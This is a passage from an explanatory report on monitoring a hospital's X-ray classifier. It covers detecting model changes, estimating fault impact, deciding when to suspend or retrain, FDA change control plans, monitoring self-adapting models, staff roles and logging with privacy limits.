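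Those probabilities also fluctuated when nothing had changed, because servers process requests in varying batches and on different hardware. The researchers therefore compared averages over 24 hours. The X-ray hospital should also account for normal variation by rerunning its 50 images several times at the start, measuring how much the scores vary, and allowing for that in its "no change" limit.

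If the supplier returns only a class, the choice of images matters more. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proved that when a language model runs with almost no randomness, a small change is very easy to detect from an input whose best answers are tied and nearly undetectable from an input with one clear best answer. Its method finds ties by repeating random inputs and keeping those that get more than one answer. The method detected changes as well as methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that see only the answers. The X-ray equivalent of a tie is an image that scores about 0.50, since moving its score by 0.01 can change its class. A changed answer on such an image shows that the model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. The hospital should therefore also store clear examples of the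 abnormalities that would be most harmful to miss.

### What a fixed set cannot reveal

The stored images never change, so rerunning them cannot detect a change in the patients or a new definition of "abnormal". If the hospital sends the images straight to the supplier's server, the rerun also misses faults in the scanners and the data feed. If the set contains no examples of a rare fracture, a new version could do worse on that fracture without changing any answer in the set. A supplier could also recognise the repeated images and return stored answers, although Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to its reputation would deter this.

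Some faults affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to one Claude model. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, a hospital sending one test request a day would take about six days on average to encounter it. Fifty requests would almost certainly include an affected one, but the hospital would have to look at individual answers, since the average might barely move. Even a clear alarm would not show whether the model or the hardware had changed, so the hospital would still have to ask the supplier.

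### Counterfactual model testing

When several of these checks raise alarms together, the hospital needs to know how much each problem matters. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the observed changes on old data with known labels and measuring the effect on the model. In their music-service example, importance weighting worked when customers' behaviour changed but not when a failed join set half of the activity records to zero, which shows why the cause has to be known first. The table also covers optimal transport and the two changes combined, and gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

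| Change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gives more weight to earlier customers whose records resemble the new ones. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an earlier one so that the total difference in values is as small as possible, and assumes that the earlier customer's label still applies. To see how each can fail, suppose in a simplified example that the model predicts every customer with no recorded activity will leave, and the number of such customers rises from 100 to 550 in every 1,000.

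| Situation | Recorded as inactive | Recorded as active | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 100, of whom 50 leave | 900, of whom 36 leave | 0.54 |
| Customers listen less | 550, of whom 275 leave | 450, of whom 18 leave | 0.65 |
| Failed join | 550, of whom 68 leave | 450, of whom 18 leave | 0.21 |

The recorded activity is identical in the last two rows, so each method gives the same estimate for both. Importance weighting assumes that half of the customers recorded as inactive will leave, as before, so it estimates 0.65. That is far too high after a failed join, because most of these customers are still listening. Optimal transport assumes that 450 active customers are recorded as inactive, so it estimates 0.21. That is right for the failed join but far too low if the customers have stopped listening.

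The proposed method uses the pipeline's records to separate the two causes. If the log shows that the join failed for half of the customers, the software applies the same failure to a random half of the labelled reference data and fills the gaps as the real pipeline would. It then uses importance weighting to match the current population, based only on information the fault did not affect, such as customers' age and country or the activity of customers whose join succeeded. In the simplified example, listening has not declined if 10% of customers with a successful join are inactive, as before, but it has declined if 55% are. The software then runs the model on the altered and weighted reference data and compares its predictions with the known labels.

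The same procedure estimates the benefit of a repair. If V(G, M) is performance with population G and pipeline M, the gain from repairing fault j is

gain = V(G now, M now with j repaired) − V(G now, M now).

Both terms use the current population, because the same repair can matter more for some customers than for others.

Leest and colleagues added simulated faults to 12 benchmark datasets and to data on music subscriptions, trip durations and loans. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, in percentage points.

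| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 benchmarks, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Music service, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Music service, stale values | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Loans, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The combined method was usually the most accurate, though for the loans it was slightly less accurate than assuming no change. Accounting for the current population improved the average estimate of repair gains for every dataset, type of fault and performance measure. When four faults occurred together and the software had information about only some of them, the estimates were less accurate but still useful.

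In the twelve-week simulation, true labels took 37 days to arrive, so the estimates would have let engineers start work sooner. In week 9 the method correctly identified an error in currency units as the most valuable repair, although it underestimated the gain. Without the adjustment for the current population, the same repair appeared slightly harmful. In week 12, refreshing the stale activity data would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled for a reason not reflected in the unaffected data.

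The method suits opaque classifiers because it only needs to run the model, without access to its internals. It requires a labelled reference set and a pipeline that logs its own faults. In the main experiments, the researchers told the software which faults had occurred, whereas a real engineer would first have to find them. They tested it only on tabular data with fairly simple pipelines. For the X-ray service, the nearest equivalent would be to apply a known fault, such as a scanner's new compression setting, to the 2,000 reference images and count the errors again. This would take an afternoon, and radiologists would not have to label any new images.

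## Deciding to continue, revise, withdraw or stop monitoring

When a check suggests that errors have risen, the X-ray hospital has to decide what to do with the classifier. It also has to decide how closely to monitor the classifier from then on, which is a separate decision that needs its own evidence. A hospital can suspend a classifier and still run it in the background to find out what went wrong, or keep it in full use while cutting the audit from 50 labels a day to 25.

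### Warning and stop limits

A monitoring plan should state in advance how staff will respond to each alarm. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) ask institutions to write down whom staff must notify, what they will do, and how the service will run while they look for the cause. Yousef and colleagues also recommend that laboratories decide in advance what to do when a tool fails or declines to answer. A later section covers bank supervisors' guidance on deteriorating models.

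For the X-ray service, the limits could look like this:

| Limit | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Monthly audit above 7%, or an alarm from the checks on inputs, data feed or version | Label 200 images a day and look for the cause; the classifier stays in use |
| Stop | Alarm from the sequential test against the 8% limit | Radiologists read every image from the next shift |
| Emergency stop | More than 10% of images fail the format checks, or a stored image of a collapsed lung comes back as normal | The duty radiologist switches the classifier off at once |

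With 1,500 labels a month, a classifier whose error rate is still 6% would cross the warning limit by chance about one month in 20. That is tolerable because a false warning leads to only a few days of extra labelling. The emergency stop doesn't depend on a statistical test, because nobody should wait for a sample when images are arriving with black and white reversed.

### From confirming the alarm to retiring the classifier

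The hospital should confirm an alarm with newly labelled images, because the images that set it off tend to overstate the error rate. An alarm is more likely when the classifier happens to make more errors than usual. At 200 labels a day, collecting 1,000 takes five days. A second radiologist should also re-read the apparent errors, since labelling mistakes alone can push the measured rate over the limit. After a stop alarm, radiologists read every image while this work goes on, so that patients are not exposed to the classifier.

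It makes sense to start looking for the cause with the quickest checks. Rerunning the 50 stored images takes minutes, and reading the data feed's logs takes perhaps an hour. Breaking the results down by machine can also help. Brady and colleagues imagine a hospital with several CT scanners, where a classifier for bleeding in the brain gets worse. The records might show that only one scanner is affected and that the trouble began after a software upgrade. The hospital could then correct that scanner's settings or exclude it, without wasting money on retraining the classifier.

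The table lists the possible remedies, roughly from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Action | Causes it can cure | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Missing, stale or altered data | Changes in the patients |
| Go back to an older version | A faulty update | Changes in patients, images or definitions |
| Move the threshold | Scores that have all moved up or down | Scores that no longer separate normal from abnormal |
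| Recalibrate | Changed class frequencies; predicted risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Scores that no longer separate normal from abnormal |
| Retrain | New kinds of image; a new definition of "abnormal" | Faulty data; outcomes that the classifier itself has changed |
| Restrict use | Failure in a group that staff can recognise beforehand | Failure spread over all images |
| Suspend | Any cause, while the suspension lasts | The cause itself |
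| Retire | Failures that no revision cures; a tool nobody needs | Harm that has already happened |

An older version is a useful fallback only if the update caused the problem and the supplier still offers that version. Radiologists can take over whatever the cause, provided they are still good at the task. Brady and colleagues warn that people who leave a task to an automatic tool may lose the skill, which is a particular problem if they must step in when the tool fails. Radiologists get some practice if they label part of the audit sample without seeing the classifier's answers.

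Moving the threshold takes little work and is sometimes enough. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast-screening classifier whose update substantially changed the share of women called back for more tests. Its users had to adjust the threshold to restore clinically acceptable accuracy.

Recalibration changes the scores but keeps their order. Suppose the share of abnormal images rises from 40% to 60%, the images within each class look the same as before, and the scores were well calibrated. The odds that an image is abnormal are then 2.25 times as high, so a score of 0.4 should become 0.6. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 on the recalibrated scores has the same effect as lowering it to 0.31 on the old scores.

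Recalibration can also remove information that a model's users need. Davis and colleagues followed a model that Vanderbilt used to judge the quality of its care by comparing actual with expected readmissions. In the last year of the study, readmissions may have begun to fall below the expected number. The model might have become less accurate, or the hospital's care might have improved. Recalibrating the model to the new figures would have hidden any improvement.

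Retraining on recent cases is common practice, but Davis and colleagues note that it discards what the existing model has learned, may overfit, and may do no better than recalibration. The danger is greater at small hospitals with few cases. Retraining can also undo a successful model. In the earlier sepsis example, early treatment cut the number of shock cases among 100 flagged patients from 40 to 20. A model retrained on those records would put such patients' risk at 20%. If that fell below the alert threshold, the alerts would stop, and so would the early treatment that had reduced the number of shock cases.

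A hospital that buys its classifier may have fewer options. According to Davis and colleagues, licences can forbid local recalibration and retraining, and suppliers often document their training methods too poorly for anyone to repeat them. The hospital can still restrict, suspend or retire the classifier and report the problem to the supplier. Retirement can also make sense when accuracy is steady but clinicians no longer find the tool useful.

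### What suspension costs

Suppose each extra error costs the hospital 200 units, and reading every image by hand costs 4,000 units a day more than using the classifier. Suppose also that radiologists working alone would make as many errors as the classifier did at release. With 1,000 images a day, each percentage point on the error rate means ten more errors, or 2,000 units. The daily gain from suspending the classifier is

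2,000 × (rise in percentage points) − 4,000,

so suspension pays once errors have risen by more than two points. The plan's tolerance of two points is therefore consistent with these costs.

The figure of 200 is an average. If a missed abnormality causes a loss of 350 units and a false alarm a loss of 50, the break-even point depends on which kind of error has increased. Suspension is justified from a rise of about 1.1 points if all the added errors are misses, but only from eight points if they are all false alarms.

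Restricting a classifier's use can be worthwhile even when full suspension would cost more than the errors it prevents. In the earlier example, the error rate on bedside images rose from 12% to 18%, which added 15 errors a day but raised the overall rate by only 1.5 points. Those extra errors cost 3,000 units a day, less than a full suspension would. Reading only the 250 bedside images by hand would avoid all 15 extra errors and cost about 1,000 units a day, for a net gain of about 2,000 units a day.

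In practice, the hospital does not know the rise exactly. Suppose it labels 200 images and finds 18 errors, a rate of 9%. The true rate could be from about 5% to 14%, so no reasonable test would detect a rise. Yet if 9% is the hospital's best estimate, suspension would gain an average of 2,000 units a day. A significance test limits false alarms but does not account for the losses from waiting. But the best estimate may well be lower than 9% if most such readings in the past were due to chance.

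The hospital can also pay for extra audit labels to find out whether errors have risen. Suppose there is an even chance that errors have not risen or have risen by five points, and the supplier needs 60 days for a repair. The table compares four choices, leaving out the cost of any extra labels.

| Choice | Cost if errors have not risen | Cost if they have risen by five points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
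| Keep using the classifier | 0 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Suspend it for 60 days | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Keep using it for five days with 200 labels a day, then decide | 0 | 270,000 | 135,000 |
| Suspend it for one day, then decide | 4,000 | 240,000 | 122,000 |

The last two choices both yield 1,000 labels, enough to tell 6% from 11% almost every time. A one-day suspension yields the labels faster because radiologists read every image anyway. The classifier has to keep running during the suspension with its answers hidden from the radiologists, which Yousef and colleagues call silent deployment. A single day may miss a fault that affects only weekend patients, so two or three days would be safer. Each extra day would cost only 4,000 units if the classifier turned out to be sound.

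### When retraining is worth its cost

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a trade-off between two costs. Over T periods with r retrainings, the total is

eN × (αr + sum of the error rates in each period), with α = c/(eN),

where c is the cost of retraining once, e the cost of an error and N the number of cases per period. In the X-ray service, a month has 30,000 images. If retraining and the tests that follow cost 600,000 units, α is 600,000 / (200 × 30,000) = 0.1. Retraining once then costs as much as an error rate ten points higher for one month.

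Suppose the error rate rises by 0.1 points a month and retraining returns it to its starting level. The extra errors then cost about 6,000 units more each month than the month before. If retraining costs 600,000 units, the cheapest interval between retrainings is √(2 × 600,000 / 6,000), or about 14 months. Doubling the cost of retraining lengthens the interval only to 20 months, because the interval grows with the square root of that cost.

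Regol and colleagues also give an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile, T − √(α/L), where L is the most that one period's newer data can change the error rate. As stated, the formula cannot be right in every case, because with a single period (T = 1) it rules out retraining however little it costs and however much it would help.

A safer rule is not to retrain if α is larger than L(T + 1)²/4. A model retrained in period s is at most s periods newer than the one it replaces, so it saves at most sL in each of the remaining T − s + 1 periods, and the total can never exceed that limit. For the X-ray service over 12 months, with L at 0.1 points, the limit is about 0.042. Since α is 0.1, the hospital should not retrain within the year, although the published formula would allow up to two rounds.

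To decide when to retrain, Regol and colleagues forecast the error rates of the current model and possible future ones. Their method, UPF, fits a simple regression to a few earlier models and datasets. It then compares pessimistic estimates (the 95th percentile) of the total cost with and without retraining. They tested it on five real and two artificial datasets. The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall. Costs are in units of one period's cases, so 0.9 means retraining costs as much as getting 90% of one period's cases wrong.

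| Method | Retrainings at cost 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at cost 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain when a drift test (ADWIN) raises an alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA, an earlier cost-based method | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The drift test led to the same number of retrainings at both costs because it ignores cost, which meant too many when retraining was expensive and too few when it was cheap. UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs, and came a close second to CARA on flight delays. It still performed well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong cost ratio, which is reassuring because few organisations know theirs precisely. But the method needs labelled results from each period, and it assumes that the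 user can have the classifier retrained at any time. A hospital with a purchased classifier could at most use such a forecast to argue for an update.

### Revalidation after a revision

Which tests to repeat depends on what has changed. After moving the threshold, the hospital can recalculate the misses and false alarms from the scores it has stored for labelled images. If the patients or images have changed too, the labelled images should be recent. A retrained version needs testing on new labelled images that were not used to train it. Brady and colleagues point out that a site cannot assume the benefits of a supplier's new version will carry over to its own patients, so they advise testing each new version locally.

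Running both versions on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 1,000 recent images wrong and the new one 70, including 50 that both get wrong. Only the 40 images that the old version alone gets wrong and the 20 that the new one alone gets wrong help to show which is better. The improvement is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.5. If the hospital had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 images, the interval would have been about −0.4 to 4.4, and the hospital could not have ruled out that the new version was no better.

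The assurance claim allows an error rate of at most 8%, so the new version has to meet that limit as well as improve on the old version. With 70 errors in 1,000 images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 8.5%. The hospital would need about 2,000 images with the same error rate to bring that upper limit down to 8%.

Silent deployment before the new version goes live can also reveal slow responses and incompatible data. Yousef and colleagues point out that it cannot show how the answers will affect the decisions of people who see them, so the hospital should increase the audit again for the first months of actual use.

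### New baselines and slow decline

A revision usually requires a new baseline, because the stored images will get new scores and the daily version check needs new values to compare them with. If the hospital has redefined "abnormal", radiologists also have to relabel the old reference set or build another. The new baseline helps the hospital notice the next change, but it can hide a decline if the hospital also uses it to decide what performance is acceptable.

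Suppose the hospital retests the classifier every year, compares the error rate with the previous year's, and accepts a rise of up to two percentage points. If the error rate rises by 1.5 points a year, it goes from 6% at release to 7.5%, 9%, 10.5% and 12%. After four years it has doubled, although no yearly rise has exceeded two points. With a fixed limit of 8%, the classifier would have exceeded the limit in the second year.

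The hospital should compare each result with both the latest baseline and the limit in the original claim. If it wants a higher limit, it should reopen the claim and record who accepted the additional errors and why. If the reference set has to change, the hospital should test the old and new versions of the classifier on the new set, so that it can tell whether the classifier got worse or the test got harder. Each restart of a sequential test after a revision adds another chance of a false alarm, which the plan should account for.

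### Predetermined change control plans

Medical device manufacturers in the United States generally need a new review before significantly changing an authorised device. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets them get certain changes authorised in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. The plans are optional and the guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may break the law. A plan has three parts, shown here with an invented example for the X-ray classifier.

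| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and whether it happens automatically and at every site | Retrain on new images from the same types of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, evaluate performance and release the update | Release only if the miss rate is at most 7.5% and the false-alarm rate at most 5% |
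| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | Retraining may help with common findings but harm performance on rare fractures |

A manufacturer that follows the plan can release the retrained version without another submission. If the version fails the test, the manufacturer can withhold it without breaching the plan. Releasing it anyway would deviate from the plan and probably require a new submission first, as would making significant changes outside the plan. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan allows retraining for speed as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A version that works 20% faster with equivalent accuracy needs no new submission, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug does.

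The plans also guard against slow decline that repeated baseline resets can hide. FDA staff explain in the webinar that the impact assessment should compare each modified version with the unmodified device. If a protocol instead let each version be up to one point worse than the last, five updates could make the device five points worse. Similarly, a manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a PCCP must use the existing device as it was before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has reviewed and cleared it in a later submission.

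For automatic updates, FDA staff suggest clear limits on how far the device may change. The FDA also recommends that the labelling mention the plan and describe the changes made under it. The hospital can use this information to decide when to run its own tests, which are still needed because the manufacturer's chosen test set may not resemble the hospital's patients.

### Models that adapt themselves

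Some models change without anyone releasing an update. In test-time adaptation, the software adjusts a network's weights after each batch of new inputs, without true labels. One method, TENT, adjusts them to make the network more confident in its answers. This can help when images become noisier, but the network may "collapse" and give nearly every image the same class. According to Brady and colleagues, no AI tool with regulatory approval adapted itself this way as of early 2024.

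*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the label-free alarm of Amoukou and colleagues to models that adapt during use. It flags likely errors by the model's own low confidence, so it needs no second model. Because adaptation can change a model's overall confidence, the software runs each newly adapted model on 1,000 labelled reference cases and resets the confidence threshold to the level that best separates errors from correct answers. The lower bound covers the average risk of all the adapted models so far. The upper bound always comes from the original model, so gradual adaptation cannot shift the baseline.

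The researchers tested the method with four ways of adapting a model, a tolerance of five percentage points and a 20% chance of a false alarm. When they added severe noise to everyday photographs, the alarm went off within 25 batches for every adaptation method. It also went off for yearbook portraits from later years, where the error rate had risen beyond the tolerance. It did not go off for unchanged photographs, or for satellite images whose error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. In a separate test, they made TENT adapt much too fast, until the network put all images into one class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards.

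Confidence worked poorly as a signal for methods that adapt only a network's last layer. The bound became so loose that the alarm failed under severe noise, and the researchers had to use a different signal, the distance between an image and the typical member of each class. The guarantee assumes that false flags do not become much more common in the new data. This assumption held in nearly all their tests, but checking it requires true labels. The researchers acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm. Like other tests of average risk, the method reacts slowly to a failure that follows a long period of good performance.

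A hospital with a self-adapting classifier could add a simpler safeguard by running the current version on its labelled reference set every day. A network that had collapsed and classified every image as normal would miss all 800 abnormal images in the set of 2,000. The daily test would not reveal a change in the patients, so the hospital would still need the audit.

### How much monitoring to keep

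Monitoring costs money too, and the right amount changes over a classifier's life. The table gives criteria for adjusting it.

| Criterion | Reasons to check more often | Reasons to check less often or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Nobody reviews the images marked as normal | A radiologist reads every image as well |
| Stability | A new scanner, ward or data feed has just arrived | The upper limit on the error rate has stayed below 8% for a year that included some known changes |
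| Label cost | Routine work already produces reliable labels | Each label requires a biopsy or a long wait |
| Changed use | The classifier is used on new patients or with less supervision | The hospital restricts it to patients on whom it does well |
| Replacement | A new version is in its first months | No system uses the old version any more |
| Retirement | Past errors may still be causing harm | The classifier no longer affects any decision |

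Several of these criteria fit into one calculation. If the hospital labels n images a day, a year of labels costs 365bn, where b is the cost per label. Suppose the hospital expects f failures a year, needs K labels to detect each one, and loses H units for every day of delay. The failures then cost fHK/n a year, and the total is lowest at

n = √(fHK / 365b).

For a rise from 6% to 12%, K is about 310 labels with the sequential test against the 8% limit. Each day of delay causes 60 extra errors, which cost 12,000 units. Suspension would cost 4,000 a day, so H is 8,000. If a label costs ten units and the hospital expects one such failure a year, it should label about 26 images a day. Its current 50 a day would be right if it expected nearly four failures a year. If failures became a quarter as frequent, the best number would only halve. The formula therefore shows that a good record justifies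 a smaller audit long before it justifies ending the audit, though it covers only one kind of failure and f, the expected number of failures a year, is mostly guesswork.

A record without alarms is weak evidence that monitoring can stop. Suppose the hospital labels 100 images a month and raises an alarm at 14 or more errors, which keeps the monthly chance of a false alarm below 5% at an error rate of 8%. A classifier with a 10% error rate would have a 20% chance of causing no alarm in a year. If the rate had reached 10% only in the last month, the chance of no alarm that month would be 88%. The hospital should base its decision on an upper limit for the current error rate, but 100 labels a month are too few to give a useful one.

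A year without apparent problems may also be one in which nothing important changed, in which case it is weak evidence of how the classifier will handle the next scanner. Monitoring may have helped staff repair small faults before they affected the error rate. Or the monitor may have stopped working, which the hospital can test by giving it records with deliberately wrong answers and checking that the alarm goes off.

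Brady and colleagues word their yearly minimum in two ways. In one passage, they say institutions should reconsider at least once a year whether they need to assess a model's performance. In another, they say institutions should re-evaluate the performance of all models in clinical use at least once a year. The second rule is safer, because the first would let a committee decide every year not to measure anything, and that decision would have to rest on old data. Brady and colleagues also recommend more frequent checks when a failure would put patients at greater risk, and suggest that changes in equipment or patients could trigger an extra check.

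Even a real yearly test is a minimum, because a failure that starts at a random time would go undetected for six months on average. If the X-ray classifier's error rate rose to 12%, it would make about 11,000 extra errors in those six months. A yearly test suits a tool whose mistakes are easy to spot and correct, such as one that sorts images by body part before a radiologist reads them.

Brady and colleagues expect that continuous monitoring systems will be too expensive for most institutions to build, and they suggest shared registries that collect results from many sites. Davis and colleagues likewise propose that small health systems pool their data. If a hospital cannot collect enough labels to support a high-risk claim even by pooling data, it should restrict or retire the classifier rather than keep using it unmonitored.

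The hospital can stop measuring current errors once the classifier no longer affects any decision. It should check this in the software's logs, because an old score may still determine the order of a radiologist's worklist after the classifier no longer appears on screen. If monitoring ends for lack of money while the classifier is still in use, the assurance claim should lapse, because nobody is testing its assumptions.

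### After retirement

The hospital needs to keep records after it stops using the classifier, because a small tumour missed in the last week of use may not cause symptoms for two years. It should keep each image with its score, class, model version and threshold, along with the audit labels and the reasons for past decisions. Without the version and threshold, nobody could work out which patients a fault had affected. The hospital should also ask the supplier to keep a working copy of the retired version, because investigators may need to rerun it.

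If the hospital retires the classifier because of a failure, it also has to decide whether to look for the patients the failure harmed. Suppose misses doubled from 30 to 60 a day for the last 30 days, adding 900 missed abnormalities to the roughly 18,900 images marked as normal in that time. Re-reading all these images at seven units each would cost about 132,000 units, or about 147 for each additional miss, which is less than the 200 units assumed for an average error. If the failure lasted longer, radiologists could start with the patients for whom a delay is most dangerous. They should also re-read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many abnormal images remain undiscovered.

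## People, records and software

A monitoring plan works only if somebody sees the alarm, can trace its cause and has the authority to act. Staff also need records made before anything went wrong. An invented case from the X-ray hospital shows how the work is divided.

### One alarm, from log entry to closed case

On Monday morning, a technician updates the software on two of the hospital's five portable X-ray machines, changing how they adjust contrast. The two machines take 100 images that day, and 30 fail the automatic brightness check. Those 30 are 3% of the hospital's 1,000 images, which is above the 1% limit for the data feed but below the 10% that would trigger an emergency stop.

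| Time | Who acts | Action | Entry in the case record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8:00 | Operator | Opens a case, reruns the 50 stored images, raises the audit to 200 labels a day | Alarm, measured value, limit, classifier version, threshold |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | Data engineer | Traces all 30 failures to the two updated machines | Machine numbers, old and new software versions |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | Clinical owner (the lead radiologist) | Has Monday's 100 images labelled, takes the two machines' images away from the classifier | Labels and their source, decision, reason |
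| Wednesday | Provider | Confirms that the training data had no images with the new contrast setting | Reply and date |
| Thursday | Data engineer | Restores the old setting and reruns Monday's images | Errors before and after |
| Next Wednesday | Clinical owner | Lets the classifier read these images again | Results of five days' silent running |
| Two weeks later | Independent reviewer | Closes the case | Remaining actions and their owners |

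The stored images get the same scores as before, so the operator can rule out a new classifier version within minutes. The data engineer finds the likely cause but cannot tell whether it harms patients. To find out, radiologists label Monday's 100 images without seeing the classifier's answers. They find 27 errors, compared with about 12 expected from the release test, and 21 of them are abnormal images marked as normal. The lead radiologist contacts those patients' doctors the same afternoon.

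Sixteen of the errors are on images that passed the brightness check, so holding back only the 30 failed images would have left most of the problem in place. Even with these two machines at a 27% error rate, the hospital's overall rate is about 7.5%, so the sequential test against the 8% limit would probably never have raised an alarm. The audit would have shown an 18% error rate on bedside images, above their 15% limit, but perhaps weeks later. The plan leaves the classifier in use after a warning, so the lead radiologist needs the authority to restrict it sooner.

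The machines have kept their raw data, so the data engineer reprocesses Monday's images with the old setting. The classifier now gets 13 wrong instead of 27. Since the patients and labels are the same, this is strong evidence that the setting caused most of the extra errors. Over the next five days, the classifier runs silently on the two machines' images and makes 60 errors in 500, or 12%, with a 95% upper limit just under 15%.

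The independent reviewer works in the hospital's quality department and does not report to the lead radiologist. The reviewer has an outside radiologist re-read some of the labels and asks why a technician could change the images without anyone testing the classifier. The case stays open until the imaging manager introduces a test for every scanner update.

### Filling the roles

*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) advises hospitals to set up an AI oversight committee that follows each model from selection to decommissioning. The committee would include radiologists, informatics leaders, and compliance, quality and IT staff. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten all hold posts at the American College of Radiology (ACR), whose ARCH‑AI programme recognises facilities with such arrangements. The facilities themselves attest that the arrangements are in place, so the recognition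 is weaker evidence than an inspection would be.

Each alarm needs a named person on duty and a deputy, because a committee that meets once a month cannot respond in time. The committee can approve the plan and review closed cases. In a small hospital, one person may be both operator and data engineer. Having one person as both clinical owner and reviewer would be a mistake, because the reviewer has to question the owner's decisions.

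Hospitals can sometimes assign monitoring to existing staff. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed radiologists who suggested medical physicists for this work, since they already check that imaging equipment works safely. One interviewee said that many trusts in the UK's National Health Service still had no AI committee and did not know who should sit on one. Another wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event", because staff cannot know what to report without one. The X-ray hospital could define it as any wrong answer that changed or delayed a patient's care, and record near misses separately.

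### The records behind the case

| Record | Contents | Use in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Name, version, intended use, inputs, outputs, connected systems, licence terms, owner, status | The operator finds the clinical owner and the provider |
| Version history | Dated changes to the classifier, threshold, preprocessing and scanner software | The data engineer matches the failures to Monday's update |
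| Input and output log | For each image: machine, time, check results, score, class, classifier version, threshold | Staff find all 100 affected images |
| Labels | Class, who assigned it and when, definition used, whether that person had seen the classifier's answer | The reviewer judges whether the 27 errors are real |
| Decisions | Who decided what, on what evidence, and why | The reviewer checks the delay between alarm and restriction |

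Most of the inventory fields come from Coombs and colleagues, who also suggest using them when a department outside radiology wants to use a model for a new purpose. Staff can check the model's intended use in the inventory, then either refuse the request or treat it as a new use that needs its own acceptance test.

The version history has to cover more than the classifier, because preprocessing code, data interfaces and thresholds can also change the output that a user sees, as Li and Plebani (2026) point out in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*. They recommend locking the model version for each clinical release and recording the data and software that went into it in a "traceability dossier", together with validation results and later changes. A hospital that buys its classifier can write only part of this dossier and has to get the rest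 from the provider.

Logs are often scattered, and Rao and colleagues' NIST report lists logging across distributed systems as one of the barriers. In the X-ray service, the scanner, the provider's server and the reporting system may each keep a log. An image arrives every minute and a half on average, so if two clocks differ by five minutes, three or four images could match the same entry. Every system should therefore record the same number for a given image. The hospital should also store a checksum, a short code computed from the exact file that the classifier received, because the archived copy may have been processed differently. At one kilobyte per image, the log grows by only about 365 megabytes a year.

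Records can also determine whether a new model version is used. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put principles such as safety and accountability into practice. Some of the systems it describes turn requirements into rules that software can check, and block a new version if it fails a test or lacks a documented origin. The X-ray hospital could refuse to send patients' images to a new version until the lead radiologist has signed a local test result. This rule would fail if the provider could replace the model without changing the server address.

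### Privacy limits on logging

A detailed log helps investigators but can expose patients, even without their names. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can help others identify users of AI agents. In a small town, an examination date, an age of 97 and a rare fracture might identify a patient.

One solution is to give each image a random code and separately store the table that links codes to patients, which only a few people can access. The data engineer in the example can do the whole investigation with coded entries. The lead radiologist needs the linking table to reach the doctors of the 21 patients, so a hospital that deleted it to protect privacy could not help those patients.

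Removing too much information also weakens monitoring. Without patients' ages, the hospital cannot compare error rates between age groups, although ten-year age bands would usually be enough. Sometimes the information was missing from the start. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees said that image metadata captured demographics quite poorly.

Sharing data with the provider is harder. Another interviewee said the biggest challenge in monitoring was getting consistent agreement on what the hospital may share. The X-ray hospital should settle this when it signs the contract, because negotiating during an incident would delay the repair. For example, the two parties could agree on a set of fields and a secure way to send de-identified images.

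### What the provider and the deployer each know

The provider knows what the training data contained, what changed in each version and what other customers have reported. The hospital, as deployer, knows its patients, its scanners, the true labels and what doctors did with the classifier's answers. In the example, the hospital could show that errors had risen on two scanners, but only the provider could confirm that the training data lacked such images.

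Participants in the NIST workshops described this split as an "information asymmetry in monitoring". Rao and colleagues also report that it persists because much of the relevant information is proprietary, disclosure can create legal exposure, and organisations have little incentive to report incidents.

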